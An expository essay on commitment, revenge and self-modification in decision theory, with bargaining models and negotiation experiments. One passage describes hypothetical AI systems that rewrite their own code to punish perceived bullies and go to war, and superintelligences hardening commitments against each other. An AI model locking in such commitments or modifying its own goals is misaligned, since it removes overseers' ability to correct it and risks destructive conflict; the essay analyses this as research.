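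The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, also sided against Gauthier. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong without contradiction. In a footnote, he raised a difficulty for his own view. To give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself a desire that would lead you to carry it out, and carrying it out is then rational because it satisfies that desire. Lewis answered that if the new desire clashes with all your others, carrying out the intention is rational only in a minimal sense.

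That answer does not cover the vengeful defender, whose new goals, taken together, favour retaliating. So an agent that rewrites its goals thoroughly enough will feel no conflict after a failed threat, even though its former self would regret what it does.

Lewis also thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country had survived or how many enemy missiles were still unfired. A counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war, so it could be right to launch one. That prospect would be frightening enough to deter an attack without anyone intending useless revenge. Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested that a threat of all-out revenge must still lie behind such limited plans. Lewis replied that leaders under an all-out attack could not tell that it was all-out, and would still be acting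 in the hope of saving something. If he is right, a well-armed state can deter attacks without making itself more vengeful.

### Whether the changed agent is to blame

Lewis asked what we should think of missile crews who really formed an intention to take useless revenge because their country needed them to have it. They would have been right to form it, but they would now be ready to commit a massacre. He saw no need for a single verdict on them. If good people had deliberately made themselves wicked, they were good before and evil afterwards. He was reluctant to condemn vengefulness itself, which he thought inseparable from loyalty to one's own people. But he would not excuse revenge that fell mostly on subjects of a dictatorship who had no say in the attack.

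Parfit offers a possible excuse, which he calls blameless wrongdoing. In his example, Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. This is wrong by her own moral theory, on which she should produce the best outcome. But she acts out of love for her child, and it would be wrong for her to rid herself of that love. Parfit suggests that her act is immoral but she is not. He applies this even to a case where she saves her child instead of several strangers. Part of his reason is that she could not have stopped loving the child in time to save them.

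The same reasoning would excuse a vengeful defender only if it could not drop its motive after the attack. If it could have, it kept a motive that had become purely harmful. A defender that locked its motive in place, as it may have to do to convince challengers, has a better excuse for retaliating, but the agent that chose the lock is responsible for that choice. Kavka compared such an agent to a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang. The youth risks becoming a person who kills on purpose, unlike a driver who risks killing someone by accident while speeding to the hospital with a sick passenger. An agent that corrupts itself takes the same kind of risk as the youth, even if its threat works and nobody gets hurt.

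Kavka also compared three good people who face this choice. One refuses to become worse and lets the disaster happen, and seems too concerned with his own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting himself, which makes us wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails, and Kavka thought we would be inclined to admire him most.

### Following the policy one would have chosen in advance

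Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, offers a way to get the benefit of a threat without new goals or false beliefs. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. This is a general form of the decision rule that led the defender in the challenger's game to retaliate without any desire for revenge, and it would also lead the agent to drink the toxin.

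Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, gives a similar result because of how it treats prediction. The agent regards its choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also run to predict it. If the challenger does this before deciding whether to attack, the same procedure determines both what the defender would do and what the challenger expects. The defender therefore does best with a procedure whose output is to retaliate. If the challenger makes no such prediction, retaliating has no influence on the challenger's decision, and the defender yields.

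An agent that already reasons in this way has no need to corrupt itself. It also has no earlier self to share the blame, so anyone who thinks its retaliation is wrong has to blame the agent that retaliates. The moral problem remains, because the policy that looked best in advance may require killing innocent people.

Gauthier's reason for changing his mind applies to these agents too. After the attack, the defender knows that its policy has failed this time, but it still harms itself by retaliating. Supporters answer that an agent that made an exception here would have suffered more attacks, and that one that always retaliates does better on average across the situations it might have faced. Parfit could accept this as a reason to become such an agent and still call the retaliation irrational. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether an agent should still care about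 outcomes that it now knows did not happen.

Any such average also depends on the agent's prior, which determines how much each possible situation counts. For example, some challengers may respond to the defender's policy while others attack regardless.

| Defender's policy | Payoff if the challenger responds to the policy | Payoff if the challenger attacks regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 2 |
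| Retaliate | 5 | 0 |
| Retaliate, unless there is separate proof that the challenger attacks regardless | 5 | 2 |

If proof is never available, retaliating is the better policy when the prior chance of a responsive challenger is above 40 per cent. An updateless defender with a prior of 50 per cent will retaliate, and one with a prior of 30 per cent will yield, even if both suffer the same attack and draw the same conclusion from it. If only 10 per cent of challengers are in fact responsive, the defender with the 50 per cent prior averages 0.5 instead of the 2 it would have averaged by yielding. An ordinary agent with the same mistaken prior would yield once it learned from the attack what kind of challenger it faced.

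One reply is that updateless agents do use evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. The last policy in the table does this. With reliable proof always available and a prior of 50 per cent, it is worth 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for always retaliating. But if responsive challengers can fake the proof, they will attack and the defender will yield to them as well, which lowers the policy's average to 2. The agent also has to rely on its prior to judge how trustworthy the proof is.

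Supporters can also point out that every agent, including one that edits itself, has to start from some prior. A defender deciding whether to acquire a taste for revenge needs the same estimate of how challengers will respond. However, it can use everything it has learned up to the moment of the edit, whereas an updateless agent may have to use a prior from before it knew much about the world.

As a compromise, an agent can choose its policy using the beliefs it holds when it adopts the updateless rule, and stick to that policy from then on. This uses more evidence, but it gives the agent no reason to honour a policy that others tried to predict before the agent adopted the rule. An agent that expects such predictions therefore has a reason to commit itself early, when it knows less.

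## When both sides change themselves: commitment races and escalation

An agent that hurries to commit itself before others can predict it may find that its opponent has done the same. In the challenger's game, vengefulness helped the defender because the challenger could still back off. If both sides have changed themselves, neither will adapt, though each may be counting on the other to do so.

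### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 units to divide. Two flexible agents split them equally. A stubborn agent insists on 80 and would rather have nothing than accept less. A flexible agent facing a stubborn one accepts the remaining 20. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B flexible | B stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| A flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A stubborn | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

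If B can see that A has already become permanently stubborn, B does best to stay flexible, because 20 is better than nothing. So the agent that changes first gets 80. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) quotes a passage in which Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter. Each offer binds its sender from the moment of signing, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they have bound themselves to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

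The two agents are in the same position if each must decide whether to become stubborn without seeing the other's choice. Let p be the probability that each becomes stubborn. A stubborn agent then averages 80(1 − p) and a flexible one averages 50(1 − p) + 20p. In an equilibrium where both agents randomise, these averages must be equal, so p = 0.6. Both become stubborn 36 per cent of the time, and each averages 32 instead of the 50 they would get if both stayed flexible.

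Larger demands do more damage. If stubborn agents insist on d units, the same calculation gives p = (d − 50)/50. Raising the demand from 60 to 90 units increases the share of encounters that end in a clash from 4 to 64 per cent and cuts the agents' average payoff from 48 to 18 units each.

The clashes account for the whole loss. If a coin toss decided which agent could bind itself first, each would average 50, the same as if both had stayed flexible. But neither can safely stay flexible, because a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one gets only 20.

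### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this pressure could push agents to bind themselves before they have thought properly about what to commit to. He had in mind agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice created their options. He called such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

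An agent comes second in a commitment race if it learns of its opponent's commitment before making its own, largely regardless of who committed earlier in time. Once B knows that A is stubborn, B's best option is to accept 20. B could learn this just by thinking hard about A, if B can work out what A would do. B therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about A at all, and A has the same reason to commit before thinking about B. Kokotajlo compared adopting an updateless rule to making a great many commitments at once. All agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

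In his example of how this goes wrong, two AI systems want only to protect themselves. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then modifies itself to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war.

Both solutions are respectable accounts of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The most A could gain is 100 and the most B could gain is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, with about 67 for A and 33 for B.

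If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117. Each sees the other as a bully asking for 17 units too many and carries out its punishment. If A had picked Nash and B Kalai–Smorodinsky, they would have asked for 50 and 33, leaving 17 units unclaimed. Neither could know which combination would result, because each chose before learning about the other.

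One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that a system may have to choose while it is still too young and ignorant to see the danger. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that people can't make themselves keep a terrible promise, whereas a program might only have to alter its code. A friend of his used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asked readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have committed to it. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

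Another reply is that a sensible agent would not always accept 20 from a stubborn opponent. It could refuse 40 per cent of the time, leaving both with nothing. A demand for 80 would then bring in 48 on average, less than the 50 from a fair split, so nobody who foresaw this response would gain by becoming stubborn. But the stubborn agent may have committed itself earlier, when it expected its target to follow some other policy. In that case the refusals come too late to discourage the demand, and the sensible agent averages 12 instead of the 20 it would get by always accepting. This difficulty comes up in an exchange about *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which Anthony DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

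### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the claim that agents have to hurry. It concerns superintelligent systems that might influence each other across great distances by simulating one another. Such a system can take its time thinking, provided it commits before it looks at anyone else's commitment and before it has done so much computing that others can no longer simulate it to learn what it decided. If both sides avoid looking until they have committed, neither can exploit the other by committing first, and both have reason to choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

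The essay adds a rule so that small mistakes cause only small losses. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. They take half each, and each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51 per cent. These punishments set off further punishments, but each round is smaller than the last, and both sides end up with 47 per cent.

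The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. If each side destroyed only the excess above 49 per cent, a side could demand 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other asked for only 30, and would otherwise keep the 49 it could have had anyway.

Under this rule, if both sides make the same demand, each gets 50 minus 3 units for every unit the demand exceeds 50. If both demand 60, each gets 20, and if both demand 67 or more, neither gets anything. The rule would therefore not help two agents that both insisted on 80. It depends on each side guessing reasonably well what the other considers fair.

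Within days the essay's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An opponent could harden itself so that no response would change its mind, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. An agent could then add an exception to its own commitment and yield to any opponent that hardened itself without knowing about the exception. In the division game, this gets the agent 20 instead of nothing. It also seems to give no one a reason to harden themselves, because it covers only opponents that did not anticipate it. But if agents reason this way, those that harden themselves early and blindly do best, and the commitment race begins again.

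A commenter had argued that refusing the rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If many unfair bargainers disguised themselves as rocks, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse them all. The author came to think this might be a better account of why races would end fairly, but was less confident that they would. The author still thought that graded punishment could stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

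### Two suspicious defenders

Suspicion creates a similar problem when both sides adopt it. Suppose each side in the sensor example can attack the other in secret and has its own sensor. Every period, each side plays once as attacker and once as defender, with the same payoffs as before.

Using the earlier figures, two sides with accurate beliefs each lose 0.60 as defender and 0.28 as attacker, a total of 0.88. A side that fixes its prior at 30 per cent cuts its own loss as defender to 0.20 but raises its opponent's loss as attacker to 1.

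| | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Only A suspicious | −0.48 | −1.60 |
| Both suspicious | −1.20 | −1.20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B believes, A gains 0.40 by becoming suspicious, but this lowers B's payoff by 0.72. When both become suspicious, each is 0.32 worse off than if neither had. Neither side attacks any longer, so false alarms cause all the remaining damage.

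The table assumes that retaliation ends the matter. Suppose instead that a side cannot tell retaliation from a fresh attack. Its sensor then detects 90 per cent of the retaliatory strikes against it, and a suspicious side answers every alarm. After the first mistaken strike there is a 90 per cent chance of a second, a 90 per cent chance that the second leads to a third, and so on. The expected number of strikes is

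1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

About one exchange in eight lasts more than 20 strikes. If every strike, like the first, takes 10 from the side it hits and 2 from the side that launches it, each side loses an average of 12 per period instead of 1.2.

Reducing a sensor's false alarms would make these exchanges less frequent, but improving its detection of strikes from 90 to 99 per cent would lengthen the average exchange from 10 strikes to 100.

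### Arming from fear

Fear can produce conflict between states that would both prefer peace. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis described how this can become a spiral, in which each state sees its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a sign of hostility.

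Baliga cites two of Jervis's examples. Before the First World War, Britain saw Germany's growing navy as purely offensive, since a naval defeat could expose Britain to invasion but no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. The British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the British fleet. In 1903, a British army memorandum recommended building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, because Russia would gain a considerable advantage if it built one and Britain did not. It did not address the possibility that neither side would build.

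Baliga and the economist Tomas Sjöström turned this kind of fear into a model. Two leaders each decide whether to arm. Arming costs a leader c, and only that leader knows the amount. An armed leader gains μ if the other is unarmed, while an unarmed leader loses d if the other is armed. If a leader thinks the other will arm with probability q, arming is worthwhile when

c ≤ μ + (d − μ)q

Suppose μ is 2, d is 8, and each leader's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A leader with a cost below 2 will arm whatever the other does, so at least 20 per cent of leaders arm. Knowing this, leaders with costs up to 3.2 also arm, which raises the figure to 32 per cent. That frightens leaders with costs up to about 3.9 into arming, and so on until half of all leaders arm. Most of them would have stayed unarmed if they had been sure the other leader would too.

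Fear has the opposite effect if the two numbers are swapped, so that μ is 8 and d is 2. Arming is now more attractive against an unarmed opponent, and 80 per cent of leaders would arm if they were sure of facing one. The risk of meeting an armed opponent deters some of them, and half of all leaders arm, as before.

The two versions have opposite implications for how an agent should edit itself. Suppose A has a cost of 5 and can make itself visibly certain either to arm or not to arm.

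| | μ = 2, d = 8 | μ = 8, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B arms if A's intentions stay hidden | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that B arms if A is certain to arm | 80% | 20% |
| A's payoff if its intentions stay hidden | −4 | −1 |
| A's payoff if it is certain to arm | −4.6 | 1.4 |
| A's payoff if it is certain not to arm | −1.6 | −1.6 |

When arming provokes the other side to arm, A does best to become reliably peaceful, even though this leaves it defenceless against the 20 per cent of leaders who always arm. When arming deters the other side, A does best to become reliably warlike. But if B also has a cost of 5 and makes itself certain to arm at the same time, each gets −5, which is worse than if both had kept their intentions hidden.

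It can be hard to tell which kind of conflict one is in. Baliga quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who called the First World War "an unwanted spiral of hostility" and saw the Second as a failure to deter planned aggression. A leader who learned only from the First would try to reassure an aggressor like Hitler, while one who learned only from the Second might frighten a nervous neighbour into arming.

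### When anger explains an attack

In the spiral model, an aggressive act does further harm because it looks like evidence of lasting hostility. A 2024 model by the political scientists Keith Schnakenberg and Carly Wayne shows that an angry temperament can weaken that evidence. In their model, members of two groups deal with each other in turn, and each knows only how the last member of the other group seemed to behave. Friendly members want to meet conciliation with conciliation, hostile members are always aggressive, and a conciliatory act is sometimes mistaken for an aggressive one.

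People in the model become angry when they do worse than they expected and think the other side intended it. Anger makes them willing to give something up to hurt the other side. If group A becomes easier to anger, its friendly members retaliate more often. But friendly members of group B retaliate less often, because they can attribute A's aggression to temper instead of hostility, and because they expected more aggression, so it angers them less.

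To illustrate the first effect, suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is hostile. If a friendly A would seem aggressive only 10 per cent of the time, a single aggressive act raises B's estimate to 71 per cent. If a friendly A loses its temper easily and would seem aggressive 40 per cent of the time, the same act raises B's estimate to only 38 per cent. If B retaliates when it thinks A is probably hostile and tries conciliation otherwise, it retaliates in the first case and tries conciliation in the second.

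Even so, a friendly group does not gain by becoming easier to anger. Schnakenberg and Wayne found that its members would face aggression more often, despite the other side's greater patience. The group benefits from being thought quick to anger, but not from actually being so. This reverses the result in the challenger's game, because here some apparent attacks are mistakes, which no temperament can deter.

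In this model, anger cannot keep the conflict going forever if the groups start with enough trust to try conciliation. If everyone always expected aggression, another aggressive act would reveal nothing new and disappoint nobody, so friendly members would try conciliation again. Schnakenberg and Wayne compared this with a simpler kind of anger that every aggressive act provokes, however predictable. If both groups have enough of it, the conflict becomes permanent. An agent that writes a fixed desire for revenge into its goals is closer to this second kind, because its desire does not fade as it comes to expect attacks.

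### Both sides expecting to win

Wars may also begin because both sides expect to do well from them. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Fighting costs each of them 20, the winner takes everything, and each actually has a 50 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 30 to each, so both would do better with an equal split, which gives them 50. But if each has convinced itself that it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 60 and will accept nothing less. Together they want at least 120, which is more than the territory is worth, so no settlement can satisfy both.

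Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, questioned whether rational leaders could fight for this reason. Their example is a bet between Alice and Bob. Each rolls a die and sees only their own number, and the higher number wins. They play only if both agree, and playing costs each of them a small fee. At first sight, Alice should agree if she has a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons in the same way, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4, and Alice can't win with a 4. Both therefore need at least a 5. Since both can work this out too, a 5 can't win either. Only a 6 is left, and two sixes tie, so they never play because they would only lose the fee.

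When two leaders each have good news about their own armies, each should infer from the other's willingness to fight that the other has probably had good news too. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism cannot cause a war if both sides must choose to fight and either could have a settlement instead. They show that the result still holds for some leaders who misread information or start from different priors, though not for all.

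Slantchev and Tarar (2011) replied that Fey and Ramsay had examined only an informal version of the argument. Standard models of war already explain coherently how optimism leads to fighting. In these models, one side makes an offer without knowing how strong the other is, and the other can start a war alone by rejecting the offer. A side that overrates its chances offers too little, and a rival that knows it is strong prefers to fight. This happened to country 1 when country 2 refused its inspectors. Secret alliances can produce the same misjudgement, because each side counts on help that the other does not know about. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used such alliances to study mutual optimism, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*.

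Fey and Ramsay's argument is least reassuring about agents that edit their own beliefs. Alice stays out of the bet because she takes Bob's willingness to bet as a warning. An agent that has made itself certain of victory so that others will give way can no longer take such a warning. If its opponent has done the same, both will fight, each believing the other is making a mistake.

### What feeds escalation and what stops it

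Both suspicious sides would be better off if they returned to accurate beliefs together, but neither gains by returning alone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that in a prisoner's dilemma no unconditional promise by one side will produce cooperation. A conditional promise can, as with Tennenholtz's programs. Each side could commit to keeping accurate beliefs on the condition that the other does too, but both would have to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical.

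Conditional commitments are less useful in the division game. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes problems where everyone agrees on which outcome to aim for from bargaining problems, where they don't. Two suspicious sides can agree that mutual accuracy is better. But splits of 80–20, 50–50 and 20–80 all use up the 100 units, and a promise to cooperate if the other side does doesn't specify which split counts as cooperating. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the ability to make credible commitments could make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands. Agents can avoid this by leaving part of a commitment open until they meet, but they then give up some of the advantage of going first.

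Restraint helps in the sensor example even if only one side shows it. If a suspicious side mistakenly strikes an opponent that answers 28 per cent of alarms, the exchange averages 1.6 strikes instead of 10. Both sides do even better if they bind themselves to answer 30 per cent of alarms, just enough to deter attacks. In the version where retaliation ends the exchange, each then loses 0.36 per period, compared with 0.88 if both have accurate beliefs and no binding policy.

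Making clashes less destructive may not help. If two stubborn agents got 10 each instead of nothing, stubbornness would be less risky, so in equilibrium each agent would be stubborn 75 per cent of the time instead of 60, and its average payoff would fall from 32 to 27.5. DiGiovanni's agenda is meant to avoid this effect through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

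Making war more destructive can also make it more likely. In another of Baliga's models, two countries share a territory equally and each can challenge for more. If only one does, the other must concede or fight at a disadvantage. The more destructive war is, the more a challenged country will concede to avoid it, which makes challenging more tempting. Both countries may then challenge at once, which leads to war. If a lone challenger would win 70 per cent of the time, war becomes more likely as the damage to each side rises, until that damage reaches 30 per cent of the whole territory's value. Beyond that point, more damage makes war less likely, because a challenged country would already give up everything and a challenger can gain nothing more.

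## Evidence from negotiations, experiments and international crises

Much of the evidence on whether an opponent gives way or hits back comes from research on anger. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed that feelings such as anger can make a threat believable. Robert Frank developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, arguing that natural selection gave people rage, jealousy and love partly because these feelings bind them to acts they would otherwise avoid. Steven Pinker gives a similar Darwinian explanation of why people have emotions they cannot control in *How the Mind Works* (1997).

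A person can seem irrational, be irrational or be committed, and any one of these can be true without the others. A buyer who shouts at a seller to get a lower price seems irrational. He is irrational if his temper would make him walk away from a price he ought to accept. Schelling's house buyer, bound by his bet, was committed but calm. Most of the evidence concerns people who seem angry or mad, and very little concerns people who deliberately changed themselves.

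### Can others tell who will retaliate?

For anger to work as a commitment, others must be able to predict who will get angry, and angry people must do damage. *Predictably Angry* (2017) tests both assumptions with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so rejecting a low offer is a small act of revenge.

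The researchers photographed responders before telling them what game they would play. They showed observers pairs of photos, each with one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. The observers correctly picked the one who had rejected the offer about 55 times in 100, which is 10 per cent more often than chance. Responders who became angry at a low offer tended to reject it.

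A signal this weak would seldom change a challenger's mind. In the game, the challenger stays out if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If judgements from faces about whether a defender is vengeful are right 55 per cent of the time, they affect the challenger's decision only when between 38 and 48 per cent of defenders are vengeful. However, the observers had only a photo of a stranger, taken before anything had happened to make that person angry. Someone who knows the person, or can watch them react, may do much better.

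*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014) reports an experiment on visible anger in an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, each proposer saw a written demand and a short video said to show the responder. The video actually showed an actress with either an angry or a neutral expression. Some proposers saw a demand for half the money, and others saw one for 70 per cent.

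Proposers offered more to an angry face than to a neutral one when the responder demanded 70 per cent, but not when the demand was for half. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, explain that responders often reject offers below half, so a threat to do so was believable without an angry face. A threat to give up 50 or 60 cents because it isn't 70 is harder to believe, and the angry face made it more convincing. If the face had simply frightened people into generosity, it should have raised offers in both cases. But the actress whose face they saw never had to decide whether to reject an offer, so the experiment tests whether looking angry makes a threat more convincing, not whether angry people carry out their threats.

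### Anger at the bargaining table

The best-known experiments on displayed anger come from the Dutch psychologist Gerben van Kleef and his colleagues. In one, which van Kleef describes in *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), 128 students tried to sell mobile phones to a buyer over a computer network. They negotiated the price, the warranty and the service contract, and could earn up to 760 points. The buyer was really a program that made the same offers to everyone.

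At three stages, the seller received a note that the buyer had supposedly written without knowing the seller would see it. In some notes the buyer was "really angry" about the seller's offer, in others the buyer was happy with it, and the rest gave only the buyer's next offer.

| Buyer's notes | Seller's average demand (points) | Seller's total concession over six rounds (points) | Seller's own anger (1 to 5) | Seller's impression of the buyer (1 to 5) |
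|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 | 3.16 | 1.68 |
| No emotion | 540 | 173 | 2.48 | 2.75 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 | 1.95 | 3.55 |

*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004) reports that sellers conceded about a fifth more to an angry buyer than to one who showed no emotion. They also liked the angry buyer less and became angrier themselves, but they didn't bargain harder. Van Kleef examined why in a second experiment with 103 students. According to the article, sellers used the buyer's emotion to estimate his limit. An angry buyer seemed to be near his limit, so sellers thought they would have to give way to get a deal.

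This resembles the effect of Schelling's bet. But van Kleef's program followed a script and stopped after six rounds, so the experiment does not show whether angry buyers end up with better deals. The sellers' points earned them only lottery tickets for a prize of about $40. The sellers also had little reason to suspect that the anger was faked, since they believed the buyer did not know they were reading his notes.

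Many later studies share these weaknesses. *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* (Jang and Bottom, 2022) cites a review of 142 studies of anger in negotiation. Of these, 85 per cent used an actor or a program as the angry party, and only 6 per cent paid people directly according to the deal they reached.

Anger also fails against people who can go elsewhere. In *Get mad and get more than even* (Sinaceur and Tiedens, 2006), it gained concessions only from people with poor alternatives. The division game gives a reason, since an opponent that could get 30 units from someone else would leave instead of accepting 20, and the stubborn agent would get nothing.

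The effect also depends on culture. In experiments described by ScienceBlog, European Americans conceded more to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one, while Asians and Asian Americans conceded less. These differences seem to come from norms about showing anger. Asians and Asian Americans conceded more to an angry opponent when researchers told them that expressing anger was acceptable during the study, and European Americans became less willing to concede when told it was unacceptable. An agent that makes itself visibly angry therefore needs to know how its opponent will interpret anger.

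The amount of anger also matters. Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett found that some anger worked better than none, but too much backfired, according to Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?* Anger may not be the best way to look tough, either. Marwan Sinaceur, Margaret Neale and their colleagues found that a simple threat won more concessions than anger did, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012).

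*Credible Threats* (2025) theorizes that stated threats influence people through their beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where the standard analysis predicts none. If so, a bargainer may sometimes benefit from making a threat without changing anything about himself.

### Faked anger and what happens after the deal

Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef compared real and faked anger in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013). In one experiment, people negotiated face to face with someone who either faked anger or showed no emotion. They made higher demands when the other person faked anger, because they trusted that person less.

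In another experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants selling a car watched a video of a possible buyer. They asked the most from a buyer who faked anger, less from one who showed no emotion, and the least from one who was really angry. They considered the really angry buyer tougher.

These results support Schelling's view that real feelings are more convincing than pretended ones, and suggest that a failed bluff can leave the bluffer worse off than not bluffing. In the challenger's game, an exposed bluffer could still yield and get 2, the same as if it had never bluffed. If exposure instead angers the challenger and leaves the bluffer with only 1, a bluff that works half the time averages 3 instead of 3.5. Real vengefulness then has to work only 60 per cent of the time to beat bluffing, instead of 70.

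The genuinely angry buyer in the video was using what psychologists call deep acting, which means working up a feeling instead of just displaying it. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to deliberate self-change, and it was useful. But the feeling had to last only as long as the video, and the buyer never had to turn down a good offer because of it.

Displayed anger can also do damage that appears only later. In *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, by Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef, negotiators of equal power openly conceded to an angry opponent, then secretly sabotaged that opponent because they felt mistreated. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) pointed out that earlier experiments on anger had not allowed negotiations to end without a deal. When they allowed this, people were more likely to walk away from an angry opponent.

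*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faking anger brought little immediate benefit and did lasting harm. It led to real anger and made both sides less trusting, an effect the researchers call blowback. In terms of the earlier models, these opponents retaliated, but only after most experiments would have stopped measuring.

Jang and Bottom had 66 pairs negotiate over software for real money. They encouraged some buyers to act angry and others to stay neutral, and offered each buyer up to $2.50 extra for convincing the seller. Buyers encouraged to act angry got no better terms. After the deal, each seller privately decided how much to invest in the software's quality. Sellers who had seen more anger thought the buyer was less kind, and sellers who thought the buyer was less kind invested less.

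That last result is weaker than it looks, because sellers whose buyers were given angry instructions did not clearly invest less than other sellers. Jang and Bottom found the link only when they compared buyers by how angry they had seemed, which the instructions did not fully control. Some of the buyers who seemed angriest may have been difficult in other ways that also reduced investment.

People are also reluctant to fake anger. Eleven of the 37 buyers told to act angry earned no bonus for doing so, compared with 3 of the 28 told to stay neutral. Jang and Bottom then asked 125 business students to choose between hypothetical negotiations. Their choices implied that they disliked sending an angry message as much as losing about 27,000 points, when the most they could earn from the deal was 15,000. A further study found that negotiators generally consider faking anger unethical. An agent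 without this reluctance might bluff more often, but that would give its opponents more reason to suspect a bluff.

### A temper that opponents can use

In the 2006 football World Cup final, the Italian player Marco Materazzi insulted Zinedine Zidane's sister. Zidane, France's captain, headbutted him and was sent off, and Italy won the match. The economists Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas used this episode to introduce *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (2014), a study of whether people provoke their opponents on purpose.

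Researchers set up two contests between male undergraduates. In one, 140 men competed by squeezing a device that measured their strength, according to Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy*. The other depended on strategy. Anger improved the men's performance in the strength contest but worsened it in the strategy contest. When they could choose whether to anger an opponent, they did so more often in the strategy contest, where anger would hurt his performance.

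The angry player in this study had not chosen to become angry, so the study does not test whether choosing anger benefits the player. But it does show that a temper others can see can be dangerous, because an opponent who knows what angers an agent can provoke it when it suits him, as Materazzi did. In the challenger's game, the only way to provoke the defender was to attack it, and the retaliation always hurt the challenger. In real conflicts, a third party might provoke the defender into attacking someone else, or an opponent might provoke it into a fight it is bound to lose.

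The study also suggests that anger changes more than a person's goals, since it seems to have made these men worse at strategy. The defender's taste for revenge left its reasoning intact. An agent that could add a desire for revenge without the rest of anger would not become worse at strategy, so evidence about angry people may understate how well such an agent would do.

### Delegates and binding promises

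Experiments on delegation come closer to testing commitment than experiments on anger do, because a delegate's contract can change how the delegate acts. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an ultimatum game in which players could act through someone else. Proposers who used a delegate kept more of the money, whether they had to use one or chose to.

This gain did not come from commitment, because a proposer's offer is final with or without a delegate. It may have come from responders' reluctance to reject an unfair offer when doing so also takes money from a delegate who may not deserve to lose it. Real delegates may therefore help for reasons that would not apply to an agent that changes its own goals.

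Responders gained from using a delegate only if the proposer knew what the delegate's contract rewarded. Otherwise, they got less than they would have without one, because proposers expected delegates to accept tough offers.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested binding commitments without a delegate. They had 288 students in Jena play 16 rounds of an ultimatum game over 12 euros, each time against a different opponent. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a minimum share that the computer would enforce. A responder who cared only about money should have demanded 10 euros, since that left the proposer with 2 euros, the same as for no agreement.

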